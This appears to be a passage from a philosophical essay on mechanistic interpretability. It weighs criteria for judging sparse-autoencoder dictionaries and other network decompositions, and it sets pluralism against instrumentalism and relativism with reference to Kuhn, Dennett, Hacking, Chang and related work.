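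The criteria conflict in a similar way for dictionaries. In the comparison of SAEs on GPT-2, the type with the most stable atoms had the worst reconstruction, and the least stable type had the best. One can still discard any option that another matches or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. This rule alone is too permissive, because it keeps both the neurons, which nothing can beat on reconstruction, and the lookup table, which nothing can beat on sparsity. Excluding them requires minimum standards for the other criteria.

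### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to organize such standards. They begin with a dispute in which two research groups gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model, with no agreed grounds for choosing between them. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, a valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities within it, describe a causal chain and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by their explanatory virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish these from explanatory values, the properties that researchers prefer in practice, since people may value properties that do not indicate truth.

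The virtues come from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesian accounts supply accuracy and precision, and an explanation is precise if it rules out many possible observations. Thomas Kuhn's work supplies consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which here means success on data that became available only after the explanation was devised. Karl Popper and David Deutsch supply falsifiability and being hard to vary. The virtue from the fourth tradition is appeal to general laws.

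Most of the criteria for decompositions fit this scheme. Fidelity is a form of accuracy, sparsity a form of simplicity, and success under new interventions a form of fruitfulness. Stability resembles being hard to vary, but the two differ. An explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

so that every small change makes it less accurate or more complex without enough compensation. This concerns changes to the explanation, whereas stability concerns repetitions of the method that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAEs do poorly on this virtue, because some atoms improve the reconstruction with little effect on the network's behaviour, and a researcher could alter them almost freely.

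The formula also specifies how much accuracy must improve to justify added complexity. If both terms are in bits, each extra bit of complexity must add at least one bit of accuracy. But this ratio depends on how one measures complexity, and there is no corresponding ratio for most of the other virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but don't give them weights.

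Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) see promise in compact proofs, a method that tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a higher bound with less computation. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but it would take the most computation and provide no insight. The method therefore makes the trade-off measurable, but people must still decide how much computation a tighter bound is worth. At the time, nobody knew how to obtain informative bounds for much larger models.

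### Weights and thresholds

Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists can share all their standards and still reasonably disagree. He listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, each of which is imprecise enough that people may apply it differently to the same theory. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in the number of circles it needed to explain the broad features of planetary motion, but not in the work needed to calculate a planet's position. The standards can also favour different theories, and no shared rule determines how to weigh them. Kuhn concluded that they are values that influence a choice rather than rules that dictate it.

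Both difficulties arise for network decompositions. Counting active atoms and counting bits can rank the same two dictionaries in opposite orders, as Kuhn's two measures of simplicity did for astronomy. The weighing problem appears in the figures for SAEs on GPT-2. Suppose that two researchers agree to judge these SAEs by explained variance and the share of stable atoms, and combine them as

score = w × explained variance + (1 − w) × stable share.

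If w is 0.7, the ReLU SAE scores highest, with an explained variance of 0.833 and 81 per cent of its atoms stable. If w is 0.9, JumpReLU scores highest (0.884 and 62 per cent), and if w is 0.95, the TopK SAE with 64 active atoms does (0.892 and 52 per cent). The researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still choose different dictionaries if they used different values of w.

Thresholds have the same effect. Requiring an explained variance of at least 0.89 leaves only the TopK SAE with 64 active atoms, requiring 80 per cent of atoms to be stable leaves only the ReLU SAE, and no dictionary meets both requirements. A researcher could also choose a threshold after seeing which dictionary it favours. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that stating a task precisely doesn't prevent this, and recommends that researchers report their choices so that readers can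 treat them as assumptions.

Null controls make the lower thresholds less arbitrary, because researchers can measure them using the same network and method. On layer 12 of Gemma, the best frozen baseline scored 0.79 on explained variance, 0.80 on probing with five atoms and 0.73 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.85 on each of the first two but only 0.72 on editing, so its editing score is no reason to prefer it. If the soft-frozen SAE is considered too well trained to serve as a null, the editing threshold falls to 0.64, the frozen encoder's score, and the trained SAE passes. Researchers therefore still have to defend their choice of null, but they can do so by citing what it does and doesn't learn. Null controls don't determine whether, above the threshold, a further gain in fidelity justifies a loss of stability.

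## Whether the criteria separate pluralism from instrumentalism

Someone could use a dictionary that meets every criterion and still deny that the network has the parts the dictionary lists. Most interpretability researchers start from the opposite attitude. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), their informal working assumptions are that networks encode the state of internal variables in their activations, that layers combine these variables into circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can at least partly understand. Instrumentalists think that meeting the criteria gives no reason to believe these assumptions.

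### The instrumentalist argument

The argument has two premises:

- The criteria measure how well a decomposition predicts what a network does, how well it lets people control the network, and how economically it describes the network.
- A tool can predict, control and economise without describing any part of the network.

The conclusion is that passing the criteria supports only the claim that a decomposition is useful.

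The first premise is nearly right. Fidelity and interchange accuracy measure prediction, interventions measure control, and sparsity measures economy. Stability is also a virtue in a tool, since people want an instrument to give consistent readings. Null controls fit the premise less well because they test where a decomposition's success comes from rather than how successful it is, though an instrumentalist may want to know the source too.

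Constellations illustrate the second premise. Sailors steered by Orion for centuries, although its bright stars lie at very different distances from the Earth and have almost no effect on one another. The Pleiades are also useful to observers, but gravity holds them together, so unlike Orion they form a group whether or not anyone is looking.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises, however. If a tool can succeed without describing the network's parts, success is not proof that it describes them, but it may still be evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio

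P(a decomposition passes, given that its parts are right) / P(it passes, given that its parts are wrong).

If false decompositions pass a test about as often as true ones, passing it provides almost no evidence that a decomposition is true. This happened with Llama's arithmetic, where false carries passed interchange tests about as often as a true carry could have. False decompositions may pass other tests much less often than true ones, so the instrumentalist has to make the case test by test.

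### When every activation is on view

The best-known modern relative of instrumentalism is Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, from *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories that are correct about everything observable. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate, and can remain agnostic about whether electrons exist.

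This agnosticism depends on a distinction between what people can observe and what they can't, which is little help with neural networks because a researcher can print every activation, set any of them to any value and run the network again. Nobody in this dispute doubts the printed values, though a strict empiricist might object that people observe only a screen. Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers and psychologists long imagined having such access to a brain, and many argued that even with it, most of the work of explaining thought would remain.

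Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, as unseen entities that researchers must posit to explain what they see. The comparison is only partly right, because the diagonal is as observable as the neurons are. Anyone can calculate its coefficient for the activation (2, 2) from the printout, as (2 + 2)/√2. But the printout of one activation does not show whether the network treats that direction as a unit. The dispute is therefore about which of many visible groupings are parts, as with Orion and the Pleiades.

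An instrumentalist about networks can be a sceptic or a denier. A sceptic thinks there is a fact about which directions the later layers use, but that the usual tests have not established it, and could be persuaded by better tests. A denier thinks there is no such fact, which is hard to maintain in simple cases. If a neuron's activation tracks the gender of a sentence's subject but the neuron has no outgoing connections, later layers do not use it, whatever anyone's purposes are. So in at least one sense of "part", whether a direction is part of the network does not depend on anyone's purposes. In this sense, a direction is a part if later layers respond to it separately when the network runs normally. How separately they respond may be a matter of degree, but it is still a fact about the network.

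### Control without use

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking argues for realism from laboratory practice. He describes physicists looking for fractions of an electron's charge on a small ball of niobium, who sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons to adjust its charge. Hacking concludes that things one can spray are real. In his view, once experimenters routinely use electrons to investigate something else, they can no longer regard electrons as a convenient hypothesis.

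Some directions control a network's outputs although the network hardly uses them. One example is the parasite feature that seemed to be Llama's carry variable. Exchanging activations in its plane changed the model's sums, but removing the plane hardly affected the model's accuracy. Such cases weaken the analogous argument for networks, that a direction must be real if adding it to the activations makes a model write in French.

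Another, more general objection is that control cannot favour one algorithm over another if it was guaranteed in advance. Geiger and colleagues observe that if researchers may choose any mapping between an algorithm and a network, however gerrymandered, they are guaranteed perfect control relative to that algorithm. Under the conditions of the triviality theorem, this holds for every algorithm that solves the task. Hacking's physicists had no such guarantee, and their electron sources could easily have failed.

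Hacking's argument can be repaired by asking for more than control. Jacqueline Harding, a co-author of Geiger and colleagues' paper, proposed three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a property, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate in terms of experiments:

- Information: a classifier can read the property from the pattern.
- Use: removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
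- Misrepresentation: copying the pattern from an input that has the property into one that lacks it makes the network more likely to treat the second input as having it.

The carry plane comes close to failing the condition of use. Failing it would not prove that the network doesn't use the plane, because a backup elsewhere in the network may hide the effect of damaging it. But we could no longer infer that the plane is real just because manipulating it controls the network's behavior.

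These conditions are less good at detecting incorrect divisions into parts. Suppose that the later layers read French from the first neuron and legal text from the second, and do not process the combination separately. The diagonal still passes, because its coefficient is highest for French legal text, removing it from (2, 2) leaves nothing, and copying it into (0, 0) gives (2, 2), which has the same effect on later layers as French legal text. The fault appears only in mixed cases. Copying the diagonal coefficient of (2, 2) into the French activation (2, 0) gives (3, 1), which overstates the French and understates the legal content. Copying the second neuron's value instead gives the correct result, (2, 2). Manipulation can therefore show that a network uses the information in a region of its activations, but showing how the network divides that information requires testing carefully chosen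 combinations.

### Patterns that compress

Perhaps a part need only be a useful pattern. Dennett (1991) defended this idea for beliefs in *Real Patterns*. The argument begins with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Each picture was made by printing five black bars and adding random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "five bars" and a list of the exceptions takes fewer, unless the noise is overwhelming. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

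Dennett's next example, the Game of Life, resembles a neural network in that nothing is hidden. It is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell is set to on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and is set to off otherwise. Anyone can predict the whole future of the grid from this rule. Players also talk about "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid, although no cell moves. In principle, a configuration of about 10¹³ cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess. An observer who knew this could predict its next output vastly more easily by thinking about chess moves than by calculating the states of trillions of cells. Dennett concludes from the success of such predictions that the chess-playing pattern is real.

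Dennett also allows for conflicting patterns in the same data. Two observers may attribute different beliefs to a person and both predict the person's behaviour well overall, each treating the occasional cases where the other does better as noise. Dennett holds that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" with no deeper fact to decide between them.

Two different descriptions of the dots can be almost the same length. Listing the exceptions to a pattern takes about 730 bits if a quarter of the dots are exceptions, and about 258 bits if one in twenty is. A simple pattern that takes 20 bits to state and is wrong about a quarter of the dots therefore needs about 750 bits in total. A complicated pattern that takes 490 bits to state and is wrong about one dot in twenty needs about 748. Both totals are well below the 900 bits needed to list every dot individually. Two SAEs that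 leave different parts of the activations unexplained could also give descriptions of nearly equal length.

The philosopher James McAllister has long objected to this use of patterns. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), he argued that one can describe any data as any pattern plus a suitable amount of noise, so every pattern has an equal claim to be in the data. As he notes in later work, Dennett offers two tests to separate real patterns from spurious ones: economy of description and projectability, which is success when extended to new data. Economy excludes many patterns. For example, a pattern that matches only half the dots saves nothing, because describing its exceptions takes the full 900 bits. But many other patterns pass this test, and it doesn't rank those that are equally economical.

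The more serious objection for this dispute is that the compression criterion counts too many patterns as real. The gender neuron with no outgoing connections follows a simple pattern that helps to compress the activations, but the network does not use it. Dennett would probably answer that we should look at more data. He maintains in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which people can test by varying it. If the data include the results of interventions, the gender neuron's pattern no longer helps to predict outputs, so there is no longer a reason to count it as part of the computation.

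Under that answer, Dennett's standard requires causal prediction, a requirement an instrumentalist already accepts. Dennett leaves the choice between equally good patterns to the observer's practical interests, and declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism. A pluralist can take from Dennett the idea that two conflicting patterns may both be real. But "real" then means that a shorter predictive description exists, and an instrumentalist has no reason to deny that.

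On Dennett's view, what counts as an error depends on the pattern used to interpret a system. He describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as different computers, and so disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes. Geiger and colleagues raise the same issue for a network that almost always decides correctly whether two shapes match. One can describe it as computing whether the shapes match, with occasional mistakes, or as computing something slightly different without mistakes. The second description is more accurate, but the first may be more useful for predicting what the network will do next.

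### Prediction outside the fitted distribution

Luck and curve-fitting poorly explain why a decomposition succeeds in cases nobody designed it for. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables found inside a model on familiar inputs help predict its mistakes on unfamiliar ones. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including identifying an indirect object, answering multiple-choice questions and deciding whether a price lies between two amounts. For each task they made two changes irrelevant to the solution, such as writing the prices in another currency or adding typing errors. Every change made the model less accurate.

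Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses an algorithm that earlier research had proposed for each task. A search with linear maps had located the algorithm's variables in the model. To judge an answer to a new question, the researchers copy a variable's activation from that question into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly, then count how often the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. If the model has computed the variable properly on the new question, its value should also work in the familiar ones.

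The table compares this with three other methods. The confidence score uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The probes learn from examples of right and wrong answers, using activations either at the last word of the prompt or at the location of the causal variable. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

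| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Indirect object, familiar | Indirect object, names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe, last word | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe, causal variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. In one version of an instruction-following task, however, a confidence score reached 0.931 and the simulation reached 0.860.

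Some of this advantage comes from the method, not the variables. A fairer test of the variables keeps the method fixed and changes only its inputs. Averaged over the ten settings, probes scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the last word and 0.68 on activations that the algorithm treats as background. The gap between the first two comes from six settings, and in the other four the scores were almost identical.

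Van Fraassen replies to arguments from success that successful theories need no special explanation, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones, much as natural selection removes mice that do not run from cats. This reply works poorly here because Huang and colleagues tuned each method using only familiar data, so performance on the new currency played no part in the selection. A realist can explain the result simply by saying that the model uses the variable to reach its answer, so when the variable is wrong, the answer is too. An instrumentalist can decline to explain the success, but then has only the track record as a reason to expect it to continue in an eleventh setting.

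Unlike an ordinary interchange test, this test also requires predicting whether the model answers correctly when nobody has intervened on it. Some parasite features carry over to new words, so generalisation alone does not expose them. But if a model does not use a text's topic to judge its sentiment, a direction that tracks the topic should be of little help in predicting when that judgement is wrong. Huang and colleagues did not try this, and it would be a valuable experiment.

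The best objection is that prediction can fail even for a variable the network uses. Huang and colleagues found that higher IIA generally went with better prediction of correctness on familiar inputs, but the relation broke down as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its final answer is right. Successful prediction in new cases therefore supports a part more strongly than failed prediction counts against it. Huang and colleagues suggest using predictive success to choose between two representations with similar IIA, which would narrow the pluralist's list.

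Each piece of evidence also concerns a single algorithm located in a network. If two incompatible decompositions predicted the same mistakes equally well, the realist's explanation would have to apply to both, and it is not obvious that it could.

### Inconsistent models of one nucleus

Physicists have faced this problem with the atomic nucleus, where two successful models make conflicting assumptions about how the particles move. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours, and accounts for fission. The shell model treats each particle as moving almost independently in its own orbit, and accounts for the unusual stability of certain nuclei.

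Margaret Morrison argued in *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011) that models of turbulence may use different idealisations and still add up to a coherent body of knowledge, whereas models that contradict one another about what a thing is made of do not. It is hard to see how contradictory models could all describe the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morrison concluded that it is difficult to defend the value of several such models without treating them as instruments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* states the problem more generally. Realists take success as a guide to reality, so unless nature contradicts itself, they must explain how contradictory theories can succeed.

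The argument applies directly to a pluralist who is also a realist. The claim that only the neurons are the parts of a layer contradicts the claim that only the diagonals are. The pluralist can avoid the contradiction by dropping "only" from both claims, but then the two decompositions are compatible, and together they form a longer list of directions to which the network responds.

Michela Massimi tries to keep both realism and the plurality of models. Massimi (2018) traces the apparent conflict between them to two assumptions, that models represent a target system and that several of them represent the same one. The conflict comes from supposing that a model represents a system by matching its actual state part by part. Some models are instead used to explore what might be the case. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, use models of hypothetical particles to work out which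 possibilities their data can exclude. Such models can differ without contradicting one another because none is a finished description, and together they help physicists learn what is really there. Potochnik, reviewing Massimi's later book, distinguishes two senses in which Massimi calls a representation perspectival. The first is that it emphasises some features over others, as the shell model does for questions about isotopes. The second, which brings in realism, is that it is also directed at something beyond its own viewpoint.

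Massimi's answer describes research in progress well. Two dictionaries can both be worth having as hypotheses about how a model might work, and each may suggest experiments that the other would not. But the answer gives less support to the claim that both are correct. Once researchers have run the experiments, a hypothesis about which directions later layers use has passed or failed. The answer therefore leads to a pluralism that accepts rival hypotheses until they have been tested.

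The comparison with physics also suggests a reply to Morrison, which is that a deeper theory can explain why each of two inconsistent models works. For example, quantum mechanics prevents particles in a nucleus from entering states that others already occupy, so they can move almost independently despite the strong forces between them. Researchers know every weight of a neural network, so they already have the complete lower-level description and can ask why each decomposition succeeds. When the later layers use the French and legal components separately, subtracting the diagonal suppresses French legal text because it removes both components. This explains why subtracting the diagonal works without counting the diagonal as a part. If two successful decompositions are inconsistent, researchers have reason to look for such an explanation before adopting instrumentalism about both.

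### Realism about what the decompositions share

A more cautious realist could believe only what all admissible decompositions have in common, as we can with temperature scales. Thirty-two degrees Fahrenheit and zero degrees Celsius are the same temperature, and nobody infers from the different numbers that temperature is unreal. What the scales share, such as the ratios between temperature differences, reflects the air itself, while the position of zero depends on the scale. Dennett reports that the philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to temperature scales. Dennett thought the comparison flawed because rival interpretations can make different predictions and temperature scales can't.

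How much a realist about shared content can believe depends on the case. In one of the small XOR networks, all 12 perfect mappings put "both", or its negation, in the same neuron, but the location of "at least one" varied. The realist can make the specific, testable claim that this neuron carries "both" and suspend judgement on the rest. For SAEs trained with different seeds, the shared content would include the atoms that recur and perhaps a subspace that the other atoms occupy.

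In the two-neuron layer, however, the neuron pair and the diagonal pair share only the plane they span, and the pair at 20 degrees spans the same plane. A realist who believes only in the plane therefore has no ground for accepting the first two pairs and rejecting the third. A lenient threshold can also shrink what the accepted decompositions share, because a single poor candidate that disagrees with the others can remove a well-supported part from the common core. Researchers would have to justify the criteria before they could trust the common core.

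Believing only in what the decompositions share is not pluralism as defined here, even when they share a lot, because it allows only one correct description, which is less detailed than any of the decompositions. Each decomposition is right where it agrees with the others, and where it disagrees it is either a choice of notation or a tool. A monist could accept this account of the agreements, and an instrumentalist could accept this account of the disagreements. The proposal may well be the most defensible form of realism when the evidence can't separate the candidates, but it gives up the claim that several incompatible decompositions are correct.

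### Explanations and purposes

Pluralists often say that the right decomposition depends on what one wants to explain. Williams and colleagues, for instance, would judge decompositions by how well they serve understanding, prediction and intervention. This can sound the same as instrumentalism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi appear to defend the opposite view. They hold that a trained network contains explanations of its own behaviour, because learning to generalise creates internal structure. They call the idealised explanation in terms of that structure the network's "ur-explanation", and they see the task of interpretability as extracting it. They distinguish ontic explanations, which refer to real entities, from epistemic ones, which may use convenient fictions to aid understanding or prediction. By their definition, only ontic explanations count as mechanistic interpretability. They call an explanation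 behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

This gives realism a target, but their definition of explanatory faithfulness does not determine how to divide a network's activations into parts. It requires the activations an explanation predicts at each layer to match the network's. This rules out an algorithm that reaches the right output through the wrong intermediate states. But the neuron pair, the diagonal pair and the pair at 20 degrees all add up to (2, 2) when the activation is (2, 2), so all three are perfectly faithful. To distinguish between them, the definition would have to require a match in how later layers respond to changes in each part.

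Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts they already have and how they intend to use it. For example, guaranteeing a model's safety may require a more precise explanation than steering it roughly. So the claim that networks contain explanations is compatible with judging explanations by purpose, because the network still determines which answers are true even if a purpose determines which question to ask and how exact the answer must be.

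Judging a decomposition by how well it serves a purpose is instrumentalist if that is all it means for the decomposition to be correct. An instrumentalist who chose a direction because it suppresses French legal text has no reason to expect it to do anything else well, but a realist who thinks the direction is a part of the network expects it to help with other purposes, such as predicting mistakes or anticipating what further training will change. Philosophers of science make a similar point about natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts gold and tigers, which scientists can learn a great deal about, with the artificial kind "gold-or-tiger", which they can learn little about.

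The usual criteria do not test whether a decomposition carries over to new purposes, because researchers apply each criterion to the use for which they built the decomposition. Huang and colleagues came closer to such a test when they took variables that a search had selected for their effects under intervention and used them to predict errors in ordinary answers. Results like theirs let a pluralist argue, against the instrumentalist, that a network uses a particular variable. To defend pluralism as well, the pluralist would also have to show that two decompositions with different parts both carry over to new purposes, and that their success does not come from what they share.

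## Whether the criteria separate pluralism from relativism

A pluralist who lets standards and purposes affect which decompositions are correct also faces the opposite objection, that the view is too permissive. If one set of standards admits one dictionary and another set admits a second, then presumably some set of standards can be found to admit any given dictionary. Philosophers have debated this objection to pluralism in science for decades, usually with Paul Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" in mind.

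### What "anything goes" meant

Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that successful scientists have broken every general rule of method that philosophers proposed, and that science often advanced because they did. He wrote that the only principle that would never have held science back is "anything goes".

Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" is useless as advice, since a rule that permits everything gives no guidance. Kusch, in *Epistemological Anarchism Meets Epistemic Voluntarism*, reads it as a rough summary of an attitude, the refusal to rule out any course of action before knowing the circumstances. Someone with this attitude can still judge a course of action once the circumstances are known. Feyerabend was willing to say that Galileo was on the right track, and he attributed to sceptics the view that all theories are equally good.

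His main example is a dispute over a test for real motion. Galileo's Aristotelian opponents assumed that people always notice real motion, so a moving Earth failed their test because nobody feels it move. Galileo replied that they already made exceptions. A painter on a moving boat sees the brush move across the canvas but ignores the motion that brush and canvas share with the boat. A stone falling from a tower could share the Earth's motion in the same way. Feyerabend stresses that Galileo also relied on jokes, propaganda and his readers' prejudices. Even so, in the boat argument Galileo criticised the test using premises that its defenders accepted.

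In neural networks, a rule such as "features are linear directions" may have exceptions, as it seems to in some recurrent networks. Such exceptions do not imply that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one.

### How Chang and Longino keep evaluation

Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012) defends "active normative epistemic pluralism". As Kusch's *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015) describes it, the view is that scientists should cultivate several "systems of practice" in every field. A system of practice is a set of activities, such as measuring and classifying, that fit together well enough to serve certain aims. Having several guards against the failure of any one, and together they can serve more aims. The systems can also compete, and scientists working in one can borrow from another, as Lavoisier borrowed some of Priestley's experimental results. In interpretability,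 training dictionaries and searching for circuits might count as two systems.

Chang still evaluates systems, judging each first by how well it achieves its own aims. A system can also be incoherent, like an archaeological dig whose tools break the objects it is meant to recover. Pluralism does not determine which systems to keep. Chang advises choosing as a monist would, but picking two winners or adding a second prize.

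Helen Longino, in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), makes communities responsible for evaluation. She replaces truth with a broader notion, conformation, because a representation can succeed by being true, by approximating its object, by sharing its structure or by resembling it. A community's aims determine which of these matters and how close the match must be. But what a community accepts counts as knowledge only if the community has public places for criticism, members who respond to it, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and a fair hearing for people whatever their status. A laboratory that hid its failed controls would do badly by these conditions, whichever measure it preferred.

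Ross (2025), in *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, concludes that neither account is firmly distinct from relativism. Both offer standards for judging communities or systems from outside, but people must interpret those standards using the values they already hold. "Approximates its object" means little until someone specifies how close the approximation must be, and whether a second system brings a benefit depends on what one counts as a benefit. Chang remarks that a person with a sprained ankle may go to a hospital or an acupuncturist, and Ross finds no basis in Chang's account for assessing the values behind that choice.

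Pseudo-science raises the same problem. Suppose Chang excludes astrology because it predicts badly. An astrologer who counts vague forecasts as successes will disagree, and Chang then needs a reason to prefer the stricter reading of "predicts". That reason can't just repeat what scientists value. *Stance Pluralism, Scientology, and the Problem of Relativism* makes a similar objection to Anjan Chakravartty, who allows several attitudes, or "stances", towards scientific claims about what exists. According to the paper, he needs some further ground for ranking stances before he can exclude those that license practices like Scientology's.

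Ross is right that the standards need interpretation. A community can decide how close a reconstruction must be, and whether to compare activations or the network's outputs. But once it has made these choices, it can't also decide how close a particular dictionary comes.

Ross's remedy is to treat different representations of the same thing as conflicting until somebody finds a reason to think them compatible. That seems good advice for dictionaries too, and a pluralist can follow it. Two sets of atoms for one layer would count as rivals until experiments showed that both described the same subspace, or that the later layers respond to both.

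### Relativists have standards too

Pluralists often distinguish themselves from relativists by saying that they reject some theories. Veigl (2020), in *Notes on a complicated relationship*, objects that relativists reject some too. Relativists judge theories by their own community's standards and deny only that anyone can judge from a neutral standpoint. Veigl adds that a consistent relativist can't hold that all sets of standards are equally valid, because judging them equal would require such a standpoint.

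Kusch, in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, separates four ideas that critics tend to run together:

- Locality: standards owe their credibility to local and contingent causes.
- Non-neutrality: nobody can rank sets of standards without relying on some set.
- Non-appraisability: the evaluative terms of one set do not apply to another set at all.
- Equal validity: all sets of standards are equally correct.

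Most philosophers who call themselves relativists, he reports, reject non-appraisability and equal validity.

A relativist can be stricter than a pluralist. Chang, a pluralist, believes that chemists were too quick to abandon the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies were supposed to release. Kusch, who defends relativism, argues that the chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier's account. Richard Kirwan, who had worked out perhaps the best phlogiston theory of the late 1780s, conceded defeat in 1791. He knew of no clear experiment in which phlogiston combined with what we call oxygen to form "fixed air", or carbon dioxide, as his theory required.

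Veigl argues that a list of values only moves relativism up a level, to the choice of values. Kuhn's list includes consistency and simplicity, while Longino's includes novelty and "ontological heterogeneity", which favours theories that recognise differences among things. Both lists require agreement with the data, but simplicity might favour a small dictionary, and heterogeneity a larger one that separates what the small one combines. People can defend their values by citing wider commitments, such as Longino's commitment to ending inequality in science, but those commitments also depend on what they value. Veigl thinks that such choices are not random, but that nobody can justify them without circular reasoning.

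Chang, in *Relativism, Perspectivism and Pluralism*, instead distinguishes normative pluralists, who advocate plurality, from relativists, who tend only to point it out where it exists. Veigl also finds that the friction between the two camps comes mostly from differences in policy. She notes that a relativist may want a single theory, and that a pluralist may believe that pluralism is absolutely the best policy. This is a real difference about how many research programmes to support, but someone could fund work on five kinds of dictionary and still expect only one to be correct.

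A pluralist about neural networks can't escape relativism just by calling some decompositions wrong, since Kusch and Veigl could do the same. Calling some decompositions wrong rules out only unrestricted relativism.

### Three claims about standards

Arguments for that extreme view tend to slide between three claims:

- Purposes determine which question a researcher asks about a network.
- Once the researcher has fixed the question and the test, the answer depends on the network.
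- Nobody can legitimately criticise the choice of test.

Monists can accept that our purposes determine which questions we ask, just as a map's intended use determines what the cartographer draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can still find out whether the map fits the territory by using it.

The answer then depends on the network, which counts against unrestricted relativism. If a dictionary explains 57 per cent of the variance in a layer, no change in anyone's values will make it explain 85 per cent. A moderate relativist can agree, because a judgement that is relative to a standard may still be wrong by that standard.

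These two claims do not rule out choosing a test to suit a favourite dictionary, such as one that passes a dictionary only if its atoms match a given list of directions. Whether a dictionary passes such a test is a matter of fact, but not a fact about the network. The problem can be less obvious, as when researchers allow alignment maps so flexible that every algorithm for a task passes.

Unrestricted relativism therefore depends on the claim that nobody may criticise the choice of test. Every decomposition passes some test, but if tests can be criticised, anyone who proposes a strange one has to defend it, and the defence may fail.

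Moderate relativists do not go this far. In *Epistemic relativism, scepticism, pluralism*, Kusch (2016) says that all relativists deny there is a neutral, non-question-begging way to show that one set of standards is superior. A criticism that relies on a standard could still be a good one. So the question is which standards people need to criticise a test, and whether the test's defenders can do without them.

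### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories study layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and each publishes a dictionary as a list of directions that the model learned to use. The first accepts a dictionary if single atoms detect concepts with an average accuracy of at least 0.68. The second requires an explained variance of at least 0.80 with about 160 active atoms per input. Each laboratory's dictionary fails the other's test.

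Someone then applies both tests to Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder dictionary for this layer, in which the atoms are random directions. The dictionary scores 0.69 on detecting concepts and has an explained variance of 0.57, so it passes the first laboratory's test and fails the second's.

If the first laboratory only wanted a way to detect concepts, this is not a problem, because random directions with a trained encoder evidently detect them fairly well. But the laboratory must then withdraw its claim about what the model learned to use, and it no longer disagrees with the second laboratory.

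If the laboratory keeps the claim, the result counts against the test by the laboratory's own aims. The test was supposed to help identify directions that the model uses, but randomly generated directions passed it. Van Fraassen calls reasoning that keeps people from reaching their own goals "self-sabotage". As Kusch explains, van Fraassen thinks that a few principles of rationality, mainly logic and probability theory, guard against it whatever else people value. Probability theory is enough here, because passing the test is weak evidence for a dictionary's directions if dictionaries with random directions pass too. This criticism does not depend on the second laboratory's preferences, since it does not assume that reconstruction matters more than detecting concepts.

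The first laboratory might reply that it has its own idea of evidence. Kusch finds a position in Feyerabend that would allow this, on which people may sometimes give other values more weight than even consistency. No one can refute that position without using logic or probability, so the criticism does rely on a further standard. But if the laboratory gave up that standard, it could no longer object when somebody else's test passed random directions, and it would find it hard to explain why it had run a test at all instead of just choosing some directions.

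According to Kusch, Paul Boghossian, a critic of relativism, holds that people may rely on their own standards, even in defending those standards, until they have independent reason to doubt them. The random dictionary gives the first laboratory such a reason.

The failure therefore counts against the test by a standard that anyone who offers a test result as evidence about a network's parts already relies on. This standard is shared, which is less than being neutral in the relativist's sense. A relativist may add that the standard is itself only a human practice with a history, but the first laboratory would still need a better test.

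If the second laboratory set no limit on active atoms, a random rotation of the neurons would pass its test, and the same criticism would apply.

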